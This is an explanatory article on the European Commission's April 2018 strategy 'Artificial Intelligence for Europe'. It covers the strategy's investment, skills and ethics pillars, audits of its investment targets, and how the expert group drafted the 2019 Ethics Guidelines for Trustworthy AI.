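# The European Commission's 2018 AI strategy and its three pillars: investment, socio-economic preparation, ethics and law

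## What did the Commission propose in April 2018, and why?

On 25 April 2018 the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the EU's first strategy on artificial intelligence (AI). The strategy had three pillars: investing more in AI and using it more widely, preparing people for its effects on work and education, and settling on an ethical and legal framework. The Commission mostly announced funding, studies and guidance. It did not announce a binding law like the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

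The strategy took the form of a communication. According to *Atypical acts*, a page on the EU's official legal portal, EUR-Lex, communications fall outside the treaty's list of legal acts, and the Commission generally uses them to present new policy programmes. A communication therefore does not require companies to change their products or governments to spend money. However, Florin Coman-Kund and Corina Andone (2019), in *European Commission's Soft Law Instruments*, classify communications as soft law, meaning formally non-binding texts that may still change policy in the member states and that are useful where the Union's own powers are weak.

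### Where the strategy came from

The European Parliament had asked for much more. Its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017, requested a law on the legal questions that robotics and AI were expected to raise over the next 10 to 15 years. The law would be based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union harmonise national rules for the single market. Members proposed to start with civil liability, meaning who pays when a machine causes harm. They worried that a robot that learns from its own experience might cause damage that nobody could trace to a particular person's fault.

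In the resolution, MEPs also asked the Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. They wanted it to study solutions including compulsory insurance, compensation funds and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots. They also asked it to track which jobs robots were creating and destroying, and to work out how that might affect social security systems. The Commission did not have to follow any of this, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017) noted, but it had to give reasons if it refused.

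The European Council, which brings together the heads of state or government, was less specific. On 19 October 2017 it called for "a sense of urgency" about emerging trends such as AI and blockchain (European Council, 2017). It invited the Commission to put forward a European approach to AI by early 2018 and insisted on a high level of data protection, digital rights and ethical standards, but it did not ask for a law on AI.

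On 10 April 2018, two weeks before the strategy appeared, 24 member states and Norway signed a declaration, *Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), agreeing to cooperate under three headings that closely match the Commission's pillars. The headings came from the Commission rather than the governments. Agence Europe's *No revolution expected for European artificial intelligence strategy*, a report on a leaked draft, had listed the same three areas before the signing. According to Agence Europe's *Declaration by EU28 and Norway to boost artificial intelligence*, Mariya Gabriel, the commissioner for the digital economy, spoke on the day of the signing of "confirmation" that the areas the Commission was already working on met the member states' expectations.

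The signatories committed to little. They agreed to "consider" making AI a priority in research funding, to exchange views on ethics and law, and to discuss best practice in training workers. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG's comment *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence the European Way* (2018) described the declaration as an informal agreement that hardly anyone noticed, because Mark Zuckerberg was testifying before the US Senate that day. Cyprus, Croatia, Greece and Romania did not sign at first but had all joined by July, according to the European Commission's *EU Member States sign up to cooperate on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

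### What the Commission meant by AI, and what worried it

The Commission defined AI as systems that pursue specific goals "with some degree of autonomy" and "display intelligent behaviour by analysing their environment and taking actions". Such systems can be software alone, like a search engine or a face recognition program, or be built into hardware, like a drone or a self-driving car. The definition is broad, and the Commission's own examples included spam filters and machine translation. It is also somewhat circular, since it explains artificial intelligence by intelligent behaviour. The breadth suited a funding programme, where including too much does little harm, but a law would have needed a more precise definition.

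The case for acting was largely economic. The Commission used estimates from a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey, which put private investment in AI in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. North American investment was at least five times European investment at both the low and high ends of these ranges.

Europe had 32 of the world's top 100 AI research institutions by one count of citations, compared with 30 in the United States and 15 in China. European factories also made more than a quarter of the world's industrial and professional service robots. The Commission saw Europe as good at the science but slow to fund it or use it. In 2017, only a quarter of large companies in the EU and a tenth of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. The Commission warned that without a greater effort, the EU risked suffering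 a brain drain and becoming a consumer of technology developed elsewhere.

The Commission was also concerned about the single market. France had presented a national AI strategy in March 2018, and Finland and Germany had their own initiatives. The Future of Privacy Forum's policy brief *European Commission's Strategy for AI, explained* identified the fear of a fragmented market as one of the main reasons the Commission acted when it did.

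### Investment, uptake and data

Under the investment pillar, the Commission used the existing budget to raise AI funding under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, by about 70 per cent to around €1.5 billion for 2018–2020. It expected this to draw another €2.5 billion from existing partnerships with industry, in fields such as robotics and big data. With the European Investment Bank Group, it also aimed for at least €500 million in total investment through the European Fund for Strategic Investments, a scheme for attracting private capital. These sums were small compared with the goal of more than €20 billion in public and private investment across the EU by the end of 2020, and national governments and companies would have to provide most of the rest.

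Part of the research money would strengthen centres of excellence and link them across borders. The remaining instruments were mainly for organisations that did not build AI themselves. An "AI-on-demand platform" would give every user a single point of access to algorithms, data repositories, computing power and expert support. Companies would reach it through Digital Innovation Hubs, regional advice centres that already numbered more than 400 in Europe. The Commission also planned a dedicated network of AI hubs. It gave the example of a small maker of metal car parts that asks its regional hub how AI might improve production. Experts visit the factory, study the process and consult other hubs, then propose and install a solution, with the EU paying part of the bill.

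The Commission promised a first series of test facilities for products not yet ready for sale, covering healthcare, transport, infrastructure inspection and maintenance, agrifood and agile production. The facilities were also meant to let officials observe new technologies in use before deciding what rules those technologies needed.

Data formed the last part of the pillar. Machine learning works by finding patterns in existing data and applying them to new cases, and larger data sets reveal subtler patterns. On this reasoning the Commission treated access to data as a condition of competitiveness. Alongside the strategy it put forward:

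- a revised directive on the re-use of public sector information, such as traffic, weather and business-register data;
- guidance for companies on sharing data with one another;
- an updated recommendation on access to scientific information;
- a communication on digital health, which covered the sharing of genomic and other health data.

Only the directive could become binding law, and it was meant to open up data for AI, not to restrain AI. The Commission also planned a support centre to give companies and public authorities legal and technical help with data sharing.

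The Commission's plans for the period after 2020 were vaguer. The leaked draft included a proposal for €14 billion from the EU's next long-term budget. In the published version, the Commission listed things to fund, including more hubs, larger test facilities and research into AI whose decisions people can understand, but gave no EU budget figure for them.

### Jobs and skills

The Commission acknowledged that it could not quantify AI's effect on employment. It expected some jobs to disappear, others to be created and most to change. Earlier digital technology had mainly automated middle-skilled work, but the Commission thought AI might affect low-skilled workers more and so widen the gaps between people and between regions.

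The Commission set out three challenges. Everyone would need basic digital skills, along with abilities that machines could not replace, such as critical thinking and creativity. Workers whose jobs were likely to change or disappear would need retraining and access to social protection. The EU, which already had at least 350,000 vacancies for information and communication technology professionals, also had to train more AI specialists, attract others from abroad and persuade them to stay.

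The obstacle was legal. Labour and education policy belonged to the member states, as the Commission itself acknowledged, so it could pay for things, study them and bring people together, but it could not reform a school system or rewrite unemployment insurance. Its list for 2018 reflects this. The Commission undertook to:

- set up retraining schemes for occupations at risk of automation, with money from the European Social Fund;
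- publish a foresight report on AI in education and an expert report on AI and the labour market;
- run pilot projects to predict what training future jobs would require;
- support traineeships in advanced digital skills for students and recent graduates, through 2020;
- encourage partnerships between business and education to attract and keep AI talent;
- invite employers and trade unions to take up AI in their joint work programmes.

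None of these included a target for the number of people to retrain or specialists to produce. The Commission intended to widen the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, which helped workers whose jobs had moved abroad, to also cover redundancies caused by digitisation and automation. It expected national schemes, supported by the EU's structural funds, to provide most of the retraining. Those funds were already investing €27 billion in skills over 2014–2020, including €2.3 billion from the European Social Fund specifically for digital skills.

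### Ethics and law

On ethics and law, the Commission started from the view that the EU already had strong rules. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, was to apply from 25 May 2018. It gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of decisions based solely on automated processing and, with exceptions, a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Commission also pressed Parliament and the member states to adopt several pending proposals, including the ePrivacy Regulation on the confidentiality of communications and the Cybersecurity Act.

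The Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018, covering matters such as fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. Companies, academics and civil society would contribute through a new forum, the European AI Alliance, due by July. In June, the Commission appointed an expert group to draft the guidelines.

The Commission planned to issue guidance by mid-2019 on how to interpret the Product Liability Directive, under which a producer must compensate consumers for damage from a defective product even without negligence. AI makes that rule harder to apply because an advanced robot may behave in ways that nobody foresaw when it was first put into use. By the same deadline, the Commission would also publish a report on gaps in the wider law on safety and liability for AI, robotics and connected devices. It would also fund research into explainable AI and a pilot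 project on bias and discrimination in automated decisions.

The Commission's plan was modest compared with the Parliament's resolution. It proposed no AI law and no agency, and promised only to monitor developments and, "if necessary", review existing legal frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum described the plan, apart from its funding and social goals, as "more thinking about everything else". Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the commissioner for industry, told journalists that the EU would never treat robots as humans.

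The Commission promised least on ethics and law, although the Union can pass binding rules for the single market and the Parliament had pointed to the treaty article that would allow them. The Commission even argued that joint work on legal solutions would keep the market from fragmenting. The reason it gave for its caution was that it had not finished assessing whether existing safety and liability law was adequate. It did not rule out legislation. It wrote that self-regulation could provide "a first set of benchmarks", but that public authorities had to make sure the rules for AI respected fundamental rights.

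### Trust as a competitive advantage

The Commission argued that ethics would support investment in AI. People and companies would use AI only if they trusted it, and data protection, safety standards and redress for victims would create that trust. Wider use would then bring the economic gains that Europe was missing. In this sense, the Commission claimed that the EU's approach to technology "creates a competitive edge". Retraining was part of the same argument, because workers who saw new opportunities for themselves would be more willing to accept AI.

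This reasoning connects the three pillars, but the Commission offered no evidence for its central step. It cited no study in which stricter rules had led to faster adoption or won European firms customers abroad. The Commission also counted several laws as sources of trust that industry regarded as obstacles.

### First reactions

The employers' federation BusinessEurope made that complaint on the day of publication. In *Europe favours a responsible Digital Single Market* (2018), BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, welcomed the investment plans and the expert group, called the existing liability rules "fit for purpose" and wanted legislation only for real market failures. The federation added that the Commission was hampering AI by continuing to support the ePrivacy proposal. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), which represents the digital technology industry, also welcomed the strategy but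 listed four pending EU measures, on privacy, copyright, consumer rights and online platforms, that it thought would slow AI down. Other trade associations mainly wanted the strategy to go further. Germany's Bitkom called for greater efforts to catch up with the United States and China in *Europe aiming for leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and the software companies' alliance BSA (2018) asked for more ambitious plans.

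The European consumer organisation BEUC credited the Commission with identifying the right problems, such as discrimination and loss of control over data, but regretted that it had made no clear commitment to update the rules on product safety and liability (*European Commission artificial intelligence plans postpone hard decisions to later*, 2018).

Trade unions were friendlier at first. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way forward for artificial intelligence* counted the European Trade Union Confederation among those who received the plan relatively well. IndustriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, was more guarded. Its general secretary, Luc Triangle, wanted to take the Commission "at their word" on human-centric AI, but the federation warned that systems trained on past data could perpetuate past discrimination. Unions had sharper doubts about jobs. Social Europe's *Trade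 unions and a completely different world of work* quoted Andrus Ansip, the Commission vice-president for the digital single market, on how to respond to the upheaval in the labour market: "Just one word: skills." It reported that trade unionists were sceptical and questioned whether governments and employers were able or willing to pay for the training.

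## Did the promises on investment, jobs and skills come true?

Investment in AI in the EU passed the strategy's target of €20 billion for 2018–2020, but only if salaries, software and staff training are counted as well as research. Research spending alone, which the Commission had used as its starting point, seems to have stayed well below the target. The Commission kept several of its promises on jobs and skills, but these are harder to judge because it set no numerical targets for them and the EU's auditors did not examine them.

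### What the €20 billion target meant

The European Commission estimated that companies and governments in the EU had spent €4–5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. The Commission had spent about 13 per cent of its own research budget for information and communication technology (ICT) on AI since 2014. With no direct count, it assumed that national governments and companies devoted a similar share of their ICT research to AI. Companies accounted for about €4 billion of the estimate.

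The Commission calculated that if member states and companies matched the 70 per cent increase in its own AI funding, total investment would grow to about €7 billion a year and exceed €20 billion over 2018–2020. The arithmetic is roughly right, since a 70 per cent increase on the 2017 total of €4–5 billion gives €6.8–8.5 billion. Three years of spending at the 2017 rate would have totalled €12–15 billion, so the target required another €5–8 billion. The Commission's €1.5 billion would cover less than a tenth of the €20 billion.

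From 2021, the Commission aimed for more than €20 billion a year for a decade, almost three times the annual rate planned for 2018–2020. It did not explain who would provide the money.

### The Coordinated Plan

The Commission agreed a Coordinated Plan on AI with the member states in December 2018 and revised it in April 2021. The most thorough review of both versions is *L'UE face au défi de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), an audit by the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending. The 2018 plan had 60 measures, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states. It asked every member state to publish a national AI strategy by June 2019, and a group of national officials was supposed to keep the strategies and the EU's measures consistent.

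Ten countries met the deadline, and five of them had published their strategies before the plan existed. Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had none in mid-2023. In its reply to the auditors, the Commission took a more favourable view and pointed to the 23 national strategies that governments had eventually adopted.

A national strategy did not have to include funding, however. The Coordinated Plan had no common framework setting out what each country would contribute to the EU's targets, as EU climate policy does. The auditors surveyed the 27 national authorities responsible for AI policy, and only nine of the 20 that replied had set multi-year public spending targets. France and Germany made the largest commitments. France announced €1.5 billion for 2018–2022 and the same again for 2022–2025, while Germany set aside €3 billion for 2019–2025 and later added €2 billion.

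The group of national officials had no high-level mandate, and the Commission consulted it mainly on drafts of the plan and on the Commission's own measures. With a few exceptions, the group did not discuss the plan's research agenda, even though research received the largest share of public support for AI. A separate expert group advised the Commission on digital research for Horizon Europe, the successor to Horizon 2020, and the two groups did not coordinate.

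The 2021 revision named seven priority sectors, including health, robotics and agriculture, and planned €7 billion of EU funding for AI over 2021–2027. It left the investment target unchanged.

### How much did the EU invest?

The Commission had set a target without deciding how to measure progress, so that job went to its research service, the Joint Research Centre. Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020) developed the method in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*. They treated AI as a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity or computing, brings most of its benefits when the whole economy adopts it. On this view, a company's investment in AI includes hiring specialists, buying software and reorganising its work, as well as doing research.

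Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, applied a revised version of the method to 2018–2020. They started with total spending across the economy in four categories:

- skills, meaning the pay of ICT specialists and university teachers, plus corporate training;
- R&D;
- data and equipment, such as software, databases and computers;
- intangible assets, such as design, brands and the way a company organises its work.

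They then multiplied each item by a coefficient, their estimate of AI's share of it. For software, they used AI's share of ICT patents worldwide, which was 1.31 per cent in their high scenario. If a company spent €1,000 on software, they counted €13.10 as AI investment, whatever the software did. For training and design, they used AI's share of all patents, 0.2 per cent. For R&D, they averaged AI's shares of each country's patents and scientific publications. Their low scenario used patents and publications from 2000 to 2018, and their high scenario used only those from 2010 onwards, when AI was more common.

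This gave €12.7–16 billion for 2020, or 64–80 per cent of €20 billion. The strategy called for €20 billion a year throughout the decade, but Evas and colleagues read this more generously, as a goal for 2030. Their growth rates also imply totals for the two earlier years. The last two rows of the table leave out the pay of specialists and teachers, for which the team had no comparable American data.

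| Estimated AI investment, € billion | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, low scenario | 7.4 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 30.7 |
| EU, high scenario | 8.2 | 12.5 | 16.0 | 36.7 |
| EU, without specialists' and teachers' pay | 4.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 | 23.3 |
| United States, without specialists' and teachers' pay | 9.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

On this count the EU beat its target by at least half. But the Commission's starting figure of €4–5 billion covered only R&D, which made up just 30 per cent of the 2020 total. In the high scenario, R&D spending in 2020 was about €4.8 billion, close to the supposed 2017 level and well short of €7 billion. In 2019 it was about €3.9 billion. Even if 2018 had matched 2019, the three years would add up to around €12.6 billion, roughly what the 2017 rate would have produced with no increase.

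The comparison is rough, because the Commission derived its 2017 figure from ICT research budgets, while the Centre used patents and publications. The 2017 figure also included the United Kingdom, which the later estimates exclude. Evas and colleagues put British R&D on AI at about €0.5 billion in 2020, so adding that to the later estimates would not close the gap.

The R&D estimates are also unstable. The Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* (2021) put total investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion, with R&D making up 10 per cent, or less than €1 billion. A year later, the Centre raised its estimate of the 2019 total to €10.6–12.5 billion. Most of the difference came from R&D, where the Centre had begun to count publications as well as patents because, it said, many AI technologies cannot be patented. The 2022 report also gives two figures for R&D's share of the 2020 total, 30 per cent in the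 main text and 22 per cent in an annex, and does not explain the difference.

The broad result does not depend on this revision. The 2021 estimates imply €13.6–15.5 billion for 2018 and 2019 together, so the EU would have needed at most €6.4 billion in 2020 to reach the target. But part of the growth was probably an accounting effect. Ireland's estimated AI investment grew by 208 per cent in 2019, and in 2020 the country ranked third in the EU with slightly over €2 billion. Evas and colleagues linked the large Irish figures to multinational companies moving assets and sales revenue to their Irish subsidiaries.

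### The gap with the United States

The European Court of Auditors accepted that investment had exceeded the target, but thought the target was poor. The Commission had produced no documented assessment to justify it and had not said how much governments and companies should each contribute. It had also set no goals for what the money should achieve. In their press release, the auditors called the targets "too vague and outdated" and contrasted them with the ambition of building a globally competitive AI industry.

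The auditors' best-known finding is that the investment gap between the EU and the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, from €4.3 billion to €10.5 billion in the table. But investment more than doubled on both sides, and the ratio between them barely changed. The United States invested 1.9 times as much as the EU in 2018 and twice as much in 2020. The strategy had therefore made no progress towards its aim of bringing European investment into line with the EU's economic weight and with investment on other continents.

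The gap is wider in venture capital. In 2023, venture capital investment in AI was €55 billion in the United States, €18 billion in China and €8 billion in the EU, according to OECD figures cited in Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024).

The Commission hoped its spending would attract private money, but the auditors found little sign of this in Horizon 2020. The EU paid 74 per cent of the cost of AI projects, compared with 78 per cent across the whole programme, so private partners contributed only slightly more than usual. The Commission replied that most AI projects were at an early stage of research, where the EU normally pays the full cost. It also said that co-financing under the programme's rules was small compared with the wider investment companies made as a result, but it gave no figure for that investment.

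A scheme for start-ups also had a limited effect. In 2020 the Commission and the European Investment Fund, which finances smaller companies, launched a pilot to invest in AI and blockchain firms. By the end of 2022 it had paid out about €394 million, or 1 per cent of venture capital investment in AI in the EU over those three years. Of the 20 funded companies the auditors examined, about half were based outside the EU, and 60 per cent had not shown that they were doing anything radically new in AI.

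### Did the Commission spend what it promised?

The Commission nearly met its own target for 2018–2020. The European Court of Auditors found €1.4 billion of AI grants against a promised €1.5 billion, although €0.2 billion of the grants went to recipients outside the EU. For 2021–2022 the auditors found another €1.4 billion, €600 million short of the €2 billion target. The Commission replied that it had mobilised more than €3 billion in those two years and had beaten its target.

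The auditors and the Commission counted different things. The auditors counted grants the Commission had signed, and identified AI projects by searching their titles for terms such as "machine learning". The Commission counted money in its calls for proposals, some of which would become signed grants only later. It also used a tagging system that picked up AI in every part of Horizon Europe. The Commission would count a medical project that used machine learning to read scans, even if the project's title mentioned only cancer.

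The auditors' figure is the better guide to how much money had been committed to identifiable AI projects by the end of 2022. It is probably too low for all EU-funded work involving AI, because a search of titles misses projects that use AI without naming it there. No one disputes that the delay arose because the EU adopted Horizon Europe only in April 2021 and published its main work programme that June, so the Commission could sign very few AI grants that year.

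It is also hard to tell what the grants achieved. AI projects under Horizon 2020 led to 0.65 patent applications per €10 million of funding, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. Patents are an imperfect measure for a field in which researchers often publish their methods, but the Commission had few other measures because it did not collect results after Horizon 2020 projects ended. Science|Business highlighted one project from the audit, on cybersecurity for self-driving cars. Its plan for exploiting the results grew from eight pages to 117, but the project never led to a commercial product.

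### Test facilities, hubs and the use of AI

The test facilities that the strategy promised smaller companies arrived late. In the 2018 plan, the Commission expected €1.5 billion of EU money to go to them. By the time of the audit, it had committed €110.8 million to four facilities, for farming and food, health, manufacturing and smart cities. These started in 2023 and needed more than a year to build their platforms. The Commission had not called for proposals for a transport facility, although transport was on the 2018 list.

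Most of the new European Digital Innovation Hubs did not start work until January 2023. The auditors attributed part of the delay to the late adoption of the Digital Europe programme, which paid for the hubs and test facilities. The support centre for data sharing had shrunk to a blog, which was inactive when the auditors checked.

The Commission answered that building such a system takes time. It wrote that the hubs, test facilities and AI-on-demand platform were all fully operational by March 2024, which was almost six years after the strategy. It also wrote that the platform offered more than 193,000 tools, data sets and other resources, but this figure does not show how many companies used them.

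The strategy's goal was for the "vast majority" of European companies to adopt AI. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, began collecting data on this only in 2021, when 8 per cent of companies with at least ten employees used AI. By 2025 the share had reached 20 per cent. The auditors cite an EU goal of 75 per cent by 2030. Much of the recent growth followed the arrival of chatbots and other generative AI, which the Commission had not foreseen in 2018, so the growth is not good evidence that the strategy worked.

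### New money and no new target

Generative AI also made the investment target outdated. In its reply to the auditors, the European Commission conceded that the 2018 figure "can no longer serve as a benchmark". It agreed to work out a new one with the OECD but refused to negotiate a separate target with each member state. It argued that national targets might lead governments to duplicate one another's work in popular areas such as generative AI and neglect others, and that pooled money could pay for computing centres that few countries could afford alone.

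This answers a slightly different point from the auditors'. They wanted national targets to show whether the EU total was realistic and which member states were falling behind, and pooling money for large computers does not rule out such targets. The member states nevertheless sided with the Commission. In the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), finance ministers agreed that the 2018 targets were out of date and asked for a revised Coordinated Plan, but warned that prescriptive national targets could distort investment.

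Meanwhile, the Commission had started to announce larger sums. In January 2024 it presented a package for AI start-ups that was meant to generate close to €4 billion by 2027. Of this, €2.1 billion was for "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers suited to AI. In February 2025 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI to mobilise €200 billion, partly for much larger computing centres known as AI gigafactories. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 combined the computing plans with measures on data, skills and companies' use of AI.

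InvestAI's €200 billion is not comparable to the 2018 annual target, although it is ten times as large. The target covered all AI investment in the EU in a given year, whereas the €200 billion is what the Commission hopes to raise over several years, mostly from private investors. Both figures depend on money that the Commission does not control.

### Jobs and skills

The auditors left skills out of their review because the EU's measures were narrower than the member states', but some of the 2018 promises are still easy to check.

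The Commission had said it would open the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund to workers who lost their jobs to automation. The EU did this in 2021 with Regulation (EU) 2021/691, which lets the fund help after any major restructuring, including one caused by digitisation or automation. It also lowered the usual threshold from 500 redundancies to 200. Governments that apply do not have to prove that AI caused the job losses, which makes the fund easier to use but means its payments are a poor measure of how many jobs have been lost to AI.

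The expert report on labour markets, due in 2018, came out in April 2019. It dealt with digital technology in general rather than AI alone.

For retraining, the Commission relied on an existing scheme in which companies, trade unions and training bodies worked out what skills their industry needed. In 2018 the scheme covered the car industry, maritime technology, space, textiles and tourism, and the Commission planned to add six more sectors. Because there was no target, even a complete list of participants would not show whether the scheme had reached enough of the people at risk.

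The Commission had also promised more support for advanced digital skills in the EU budget for 2021–2027. The Digital Europe programme provided €0.6 billion for them, the smallest of its five budget lines, compared with €2.1 billion for AI.

The Joint Research Centre's investment estimates don't show whether ordinary workers learned to use AI. Skills were the largest category in 2020, at 34 per cent, but nearly all of that was the pay of AI specialists and university teachers. Corporate training came to about €0.3 billion, which Evas and colleagues calculated as 0.2 per cent of employers' total spending on training.

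A legal duty to train staff came instead from the third pillar, ethics and law. From February 2025 the AI Act required companies that supplied or used AI systems to take measures to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Digital Omnibus amended this duty in 2026. The Union could impose this duty on companies because the AI Act is largely single-market law, but the Union had no comparable power over schools or national training schemes.

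The supply of specialists is easier to measure. In its strategy, the European Commission reported that ICT professionals' share of employment in the EU had risen from 3 per cent in 2011 to 3.7 per cent in 2016. Eurostat put the share at 5 per cent in 2024. The share rose by about 0.15 percentage points a year both before and after 2016, so the EU gained specialists, but at much the same pace as before.

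## How did the expert group write the Ethics Guidelines, and who shaped them?

The Commission asked 52 outside experts, nearly half of them from companies, to write the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. They took nine months and agreed on the final text by consensus, but only after dropping the idea of naming uses of AI that should never be allowed. Some members blamed industry for this and accused it of using ethics to hold off regulation. Eleven weeks after the guidelines came out, the same group advised the EU to consider binding rules for AI that could seriously affect people's lives, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that accusation.

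### Choosing the experts

On 9 March 2018, the European Commission invited applications for an expert group that would draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, help carry out the AI strategy due in April, and advise on building a "European AI Alliance". In the strategy, the Commission assigned the guidelines to the Alliance and mentioned the expert group only through a link in a footnote.

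The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence wrote the guidelines, and members of the European AI Alliance commented on them. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members from nearly 500 applicants on 14 June 2018, according to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join, opened the same day with the expert group as its steering committee. The group's two main tasks were to write ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI and to make policy and investment recommendations for the EU and its member states.

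The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, showed slides at the European Parliament in March 2019 that listed 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Only four of the 52 were philosophers. The journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 members from industry, half the group, because they included people from lobbying associations. Their count better reflects whose interests were represented, since an association such as Digitaleurope exists to represent technology companies.

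Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, a member of the group, thought industry dominated it. She pointed out that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, by Digitaleurope, and by the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Yet the group had no academic specialist in data protection.

Nathalie Smuha (2019) gives the fullest defence of the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. She coordinated the group for the Commission, so she knew the process from the inside and had some reason to defend it. She argues that companies belonged in the group because the guidelines relied on them to apply the guidance voluntarily. She also argues that the number of seats mattered less than it seemed, because the rules called for consensus and no faction could impose its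 opinions on the others. That is true, but a consensus rule also lets a faction block text it opposes.

### From the draft to the final text

The High-Level Expert Group on AI had six months from its first meeting to draft the guidelines and three more to revise them, while also preparing its recommendations. Members complained about the timetable. The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018 and changed the document's structure considerably over the next three months.

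| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | ethical purpose; technical robustness | lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
| Requirements | ten | seven |

The draft's five principles came from AI4People, a project that had condensed dozens of earlier principles into four familiar from medical ethics and added a fifth, explicability, which covers both understanding how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it. Several members of the expert group were also AI4People authors, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum. Academics therefore had a large part in shaping the framework, even if industry changed the details.

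More than 500 commenters responded to the draft in a six-week consultation, and officials from the member states gave their views in January 2019. Many comments contradicted one another, with some people finding the draft too negative about AI and others too optimistic. Where the comments agreed, the group usually acted on them. It added advice on what to do when principles conflict, for instance when a system whose decisions are easier to explain is also less accurate. It also dropped the narrow aim of trustworthy AI "made in Europe", since people in Europe needed the same protection from systems built elsewhere.

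The most important change was to separate law from ethics. In the draft, the group had put obeying the law and respecting ethical principles together under "ethical purpose". Many commenters objected that this confused the two and might suggest that ethics could replace regulation. A small legal task force went through the text and made "lawful" a separate component. It also put more emphasis on a statement already in the draft, that the guidelines were not meant to replace or discourage legislation.

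The group delivered its text in March, and the Commission published it on 8 April 2019. On the same day, it issued a communication supporting the seven requirements, which was unusual for an expert group's work. According to Smuha, every member signed, although each had the right to write a dissenting opinion. The first page carried a note that members did not necessarily agree with every statement.

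### How the guidelines work

Under the guidelines, trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is there because a well-meant system can still do damage if it works badly. The four ethical principles draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the group turned them into seven requirements, which the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises:

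- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and humans supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data and checks the quality of the data it uses.
- **Transparency:** the organisation can trace and explain decisions, and people know when they are dealing with AI.
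- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider society, future generations and other living beings.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

The requirement of human agency and oversight shows how the group moved from principle to practice. The group started with the right of individuals to make their own decisions in life and derived from it the principle of autonomy, which it explained in the draft as freedom from subordination to AI systems or coercion by them. It then applied this principle to particular systems. For example, it wrote in the draft that an employee using AI must be free to depart from the decision the system recommends.

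The final version of the requirement allows several kinds of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene in every decision. A "human on the loop" monitors the system as it runs, and a "human in command" decides whether and when to use it. The right choice depends on the system, since a wrong song recommendation matters much less than a wrong medical treatment.

The last step is the assessment list, a set of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) reproduces some of them. Before answering them, an organisation assesses its system's effect on fundamental rights, asking, for example, whether it has a process for finding and correcting violations of free expression. Under human agency and oversight, it then asks whether the system is designed to interact with users,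 or to guide or take their decisions, in ways that affect people or society. A bank whose software recommends which loans to approve would have to answer yes and then think about how its staff use the recommendations.

The group wanted to test the list on real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time. It persuaded the Commission to run a pilot instead, from 26 June to 1 December 2019, with a survey, interviews and comments through the Alliance. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020, at the end of its mandate, which the Commission had extended by a year.

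The list is more practical than most statements of AI ethics, but it is a self-assessment, and organisations faced no penalty for answering badly or not using it.

### The dispute over red lines

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw up red lines, things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Bergmann organised several workshops and drafted red lines against autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and covert AI, which people may mistake for a human being.

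The exclusions were already much weaker by December 2018. The draft lists all four subjects under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", with a note that members had not agreed on how far these were concerns. The wording is uneven. The group wrote that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine. It supported the European Parliament's call for a common, legally binding position on autonomous weapons, but added that such weapons could also reduce collateral damage. It stated in one passage that governments should never systematically score citizens, but a few pages later worried mainly about scoring that was disproportionate or had no clear purpose.

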